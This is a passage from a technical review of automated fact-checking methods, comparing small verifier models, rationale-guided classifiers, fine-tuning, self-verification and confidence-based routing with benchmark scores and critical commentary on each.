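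Seo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ANLI, with and without 25,200 of these examples. The examples raised its macro-F1 from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover. On the LLM-AggreFact datasets, where fewer claims need several steps, the score rose only from 80.8 to 81.1. ClearCheck can also write out its reasoning before the verdict. This didn't change the scores, but it lets a person see where the model went wrong.

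Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, report a far larger benefit from reasoning. They trained a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on 24,100 examples with reasons written by GPT-4o-mini, keeping only examples where GPT-4o-mini had reached the same verdict as the human annotators. The model scored 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact, but only 57.5 when trained without the reasons. MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, scored 77.4.

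The 20-point gap probably overstates the benefit of reasoning. The original MiniCheck scored 74.7 with fewer parameters and no reasoning. The version of ThinknCheck without reasons scored 21.7 on SciFact, where guessing would score 50, which suggests a fault in its training or in how its answers were processed. ThinknCheck also had an advantage over MiniCheck because it was trained on LLM-AggreFact's development set, which has the same sources as the test set. Rao and colleagues scored only the verdicts, so the study doesn't show how often the model's own reasons are true.

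Small verifiers no longer lead LLM-AggreFact, but in November 2026 the 7B MiniCheck scored only about two points below the best decision model.

Splitting a text and checking each part seems more useful for a justification of several sentences than for a short claim. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which checks summaries of news articles sentence by sentence, caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries. One of its component models caught 21 when it checked each summary as a whole. But when Tang and colleagues split single sentences into atomic facts, MiniCheck's score fell from 74.7 to 73.3. Hobbs and Hinson's system also accepted fewer of the supported claims from Wikipedia than its component model did, 71% compared with 88%.

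### A classifier that uses a language model's reasons

Hu and colleagues designed ARG (adaptive rationale guidance) so that BERT could use GPT-3.5's reasons but make the decision itself. GPT-3.5 writes one set of reasons about a news item's wording and another about whether the story fits common sense. ARG doesn't use a set about facts because GPT-3.5 was unreliable at recalling them.

One BERT model encodes the news item, and another encodes the reasons. An attention mechanism then relates the words of the item to the words of each set of reasons. ARG combines the results as

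f = a·x + b·w₁·r₁ + c·w₂·r₂

Here the vector x represents the news item alone, while r₁ and r₂ represent it in light of the reasons about wording and common sense. The weights w₁ and w₂ vary from item to item, so ARG can ignore a set of reasons that looks unhelpful. The weights a, b and c are the same for every item. A final layer converts f into "real" or "fake".

During training, ARG learns to predict the correct label and also whether each set of reasons had led GPT-3.5 to the right verdict. The macro-F1 scores were:

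| Method | Weibo21 (Chinese) | GossipCop (English) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 0.725 | 0.702 |
| BERT | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| BERT with the reasons simply added | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| ARG | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| ARG-D | 0.771 | 0.778 |

ARG correctly labelled about 62 more of the 1,951 Chinese items than BERT did, and about 20 more of the 1,258 English items. Nearly half of the improvement in macro-F1 came from adding the reasons, without the mechanism for choosing among them.

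ARG-D is a cheaper version of ARG that doesn't need GPT-3.5 once trained. It learns to reproduce ARG's combined vector, f, from the news item alone, a technique called distillation. It kept a little over half of ARG's advantage over BERT.

ARG outputs only a label, so it improves the verdict but does not correct GPT-3.5's reasons. It is even trained to treat a false reason as useful if GPT-3.5's verdict was right, so readers shown the reasons with the highest weights could still be given a false justification.

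### Fine-tuning the language model

Developers can also fine-tune a language model on labelled claims. An early test is *ViFactCheck*, a collection of 7,232 claims that annotators wrote from Vietnamese news articles. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *ViFactCheck*, gave models either the full article or only the sentences that annotators had chosen as evidence. Some of the macro-F1 scores were:

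| Model | Full article | Chosen evidence |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large, fine-tuned classifier | 75.4 | 88.0 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 85.9 | 89.9 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 41.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma, prompted | 45.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 2, prompted | 63.5 | 51.6 |
| Gemini, prompted | 76.3 | 74.9 |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled Gemma's scores. With the chosen evidence, however, Gemma scored only 1.9 points higher than XLM-R, a much smaller model. Its lead was larger with full articles, possibly because XLM-R can process only 512 tokens and missed the rest of long articles.

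Fine-tuning can make a language model worse. Llama 2 did much worse on full articles after fine-tuning than with a prompt, and the language models fine-tuned on X-Fact learned almost nothing. It is therefore worth comparing a fine-tuned language model with the original model and a small classifier before using it.

Training on labels doesn't directly reward a model for writing true reasons. Training can also address the link between evidence and verdict. REAL, for example, teaches a model to drop its verdict when the evidence is removed, but it doesn't check the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the verdict.

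### Having the model check itself

Chain-of-verification, a method from 2024, has a language model draft an answer, check the claims in it and then revise it. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, count it among the methods that reduce errors but need several model calls for each answer. Their own method, VeriFY, trains a model to do the checking as part of a single reply. Each training example has these steps:

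1. The model answers a question.
2. A larger model writes a checking question, for example by rephrasing the original.
3. The model answers the checking question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the checking question and its answer in view.
5. The larger model decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise it ends with a refusal to answer.

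Some of these steps contain false answers, which the model could learn by accident. Altinisik and colleagues therefore tried leaving the false steps out of the training loss, so that the model sees them but doesn't learn to produce them. The results for Gemma 2 9B on trivia questions, in per cent, were:

| Version | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
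| Trained to refuse questions it had got wrong | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 |
| VeriFY, training on every step | 70.5 | 6.6 | 22.9 |
| VeriFY, leaving out false steps | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 |

Altinisik and colleagues prefer to leave the false steps out of training. Compared with training on every step, this raised right answers by 3.8 points but also raised wrong answers by 3.1. Leaving the false steps out is better only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 1.2 times the benefit of a right one. A fact-checker would probably prefer the version trained on every step, which is more cautious.

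VeriFY is unlikely to catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. The training data left out questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer twice, so the model never practised refusing to answer them. On the harder questions in HotpotQA, which require several facts, 44% of the answers that Gemma 2 9B gave were still wrong after training without the false steps, down from 56% for the original model. The method might reduce invented facts in justifications, but the tests covered only short answers to questions, not verdicts on claims or the reasons for them.

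Rechecking can also change a correct verdict to a wrong one. For seven of the ten models in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, adding a validation step after the verdict lost more correct verdicts than it gained. In one comparison, 20 changes were harmful and ten were helpful.

### Routing and abstention

Routing uses a cheap model for the claims it is sure of and an expensive one for the rest. Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 claims and is sure of 800, meaning that it gives one verdict a probability of at least 0.9. A language model judges the other 200. The table compares familiar claims, which resemble the classifier's training data, with unfamiliar ones (all the numbers are invented):

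| | Familiar claims | Unfamiliar claims |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right on the 800 | 760 | 520 |
| Language model right on the other 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Total right with routing | 920 | 680 |
| Total right if the language model judges all 1,000 | 904 | 880 |

Routing is slightly more accurate than the language model alone on familiar claims, and costs about a fifth as much. On unfamiliar claims it gets 200 fewer right, because the classifier's confidence is just as high, so routing never sends the language model the claims it could have helped with.

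A classifier can give a verdict a probability above 0.9 even when the claim is unlike the training data as a whole, because softmax only compares the scores of the permitted verdicts. A superficial resemblance to one kind of training claim can push the probability that high.

Do Rosario and Atef simulated routing between Jev and GPT-6 Astra on their 495 claims. When Astra judged the roughly 30% of claims that Jev was least sure of, balanced accuracy was 74.1, compared with 73.8 for Astra alone, and the cost per 1,000 claims fell from $8.93 to $2.92. But sending a similar share to Astra at random gave 73.4 for $2.81, and the sample was too small to show whether choosing claims by Jev's confidence helped. Routing also accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra alone, because Jev is more lenient and still decided most of the claims.

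Do Rosario and Atef chose the confidence threshold using different claims from the ones they tested the system on. Using the same claims would have made the system look 1.7 points more accurate. Hu and colleagues report that ARG-D matched ARG's score on the Chinese data when it passed only 23% of the items on to ARG, but they seem to have chosen that share from the test results, so it may be optimistic.

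Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had better results with the same two models on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Routing was 0.9 points more accurate than Astra alone on 1,610 pairs, at 41% of the cost. On two new sets of questions, Jev was 14 points less accurate than Astra, and routing matched Astra's accuracy only by sending it 74% of the pairs. Jev's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether it was right when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one.

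Before using routing on a new kind of claim, developers can label a sample and set the threshold cautiously. In Li and colleagues' tests, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy fell from about 45% to about 5% with about 100 labelled items and a cautious threshold.

Routing also works best when the expensive model makes different mistakes from the cheap one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated almost all of Jev's most confident errors when grading against written criteria. Even with the best possible thresholds, routing that started with Jev scored at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge.

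Hobbs and Hinson's system has a stricter rule, skipping the frontier model only if two cheaper models both find a claim supported with high confidence. The verdicts reached this way were right 98.7% of the time, but they covered only a fifth of the claims, so the savings are small.

Routing doesn't improve the reasons, and claims that stay with a classifier get none.

A system can also leave the claims it is least confident about to a person. When Jev judged every claim, it accepted 23.2% of the unsupported ones. When it judged only the 56% it was most confident about, it accepted 10.7% of the unsupported claims among them, and when it judged only the top 35%, it accepted 2.1%. At 35%, 97% of the claims it accepted were supported, but a newsroom would have to check the other 65 of every 100 claims itself.
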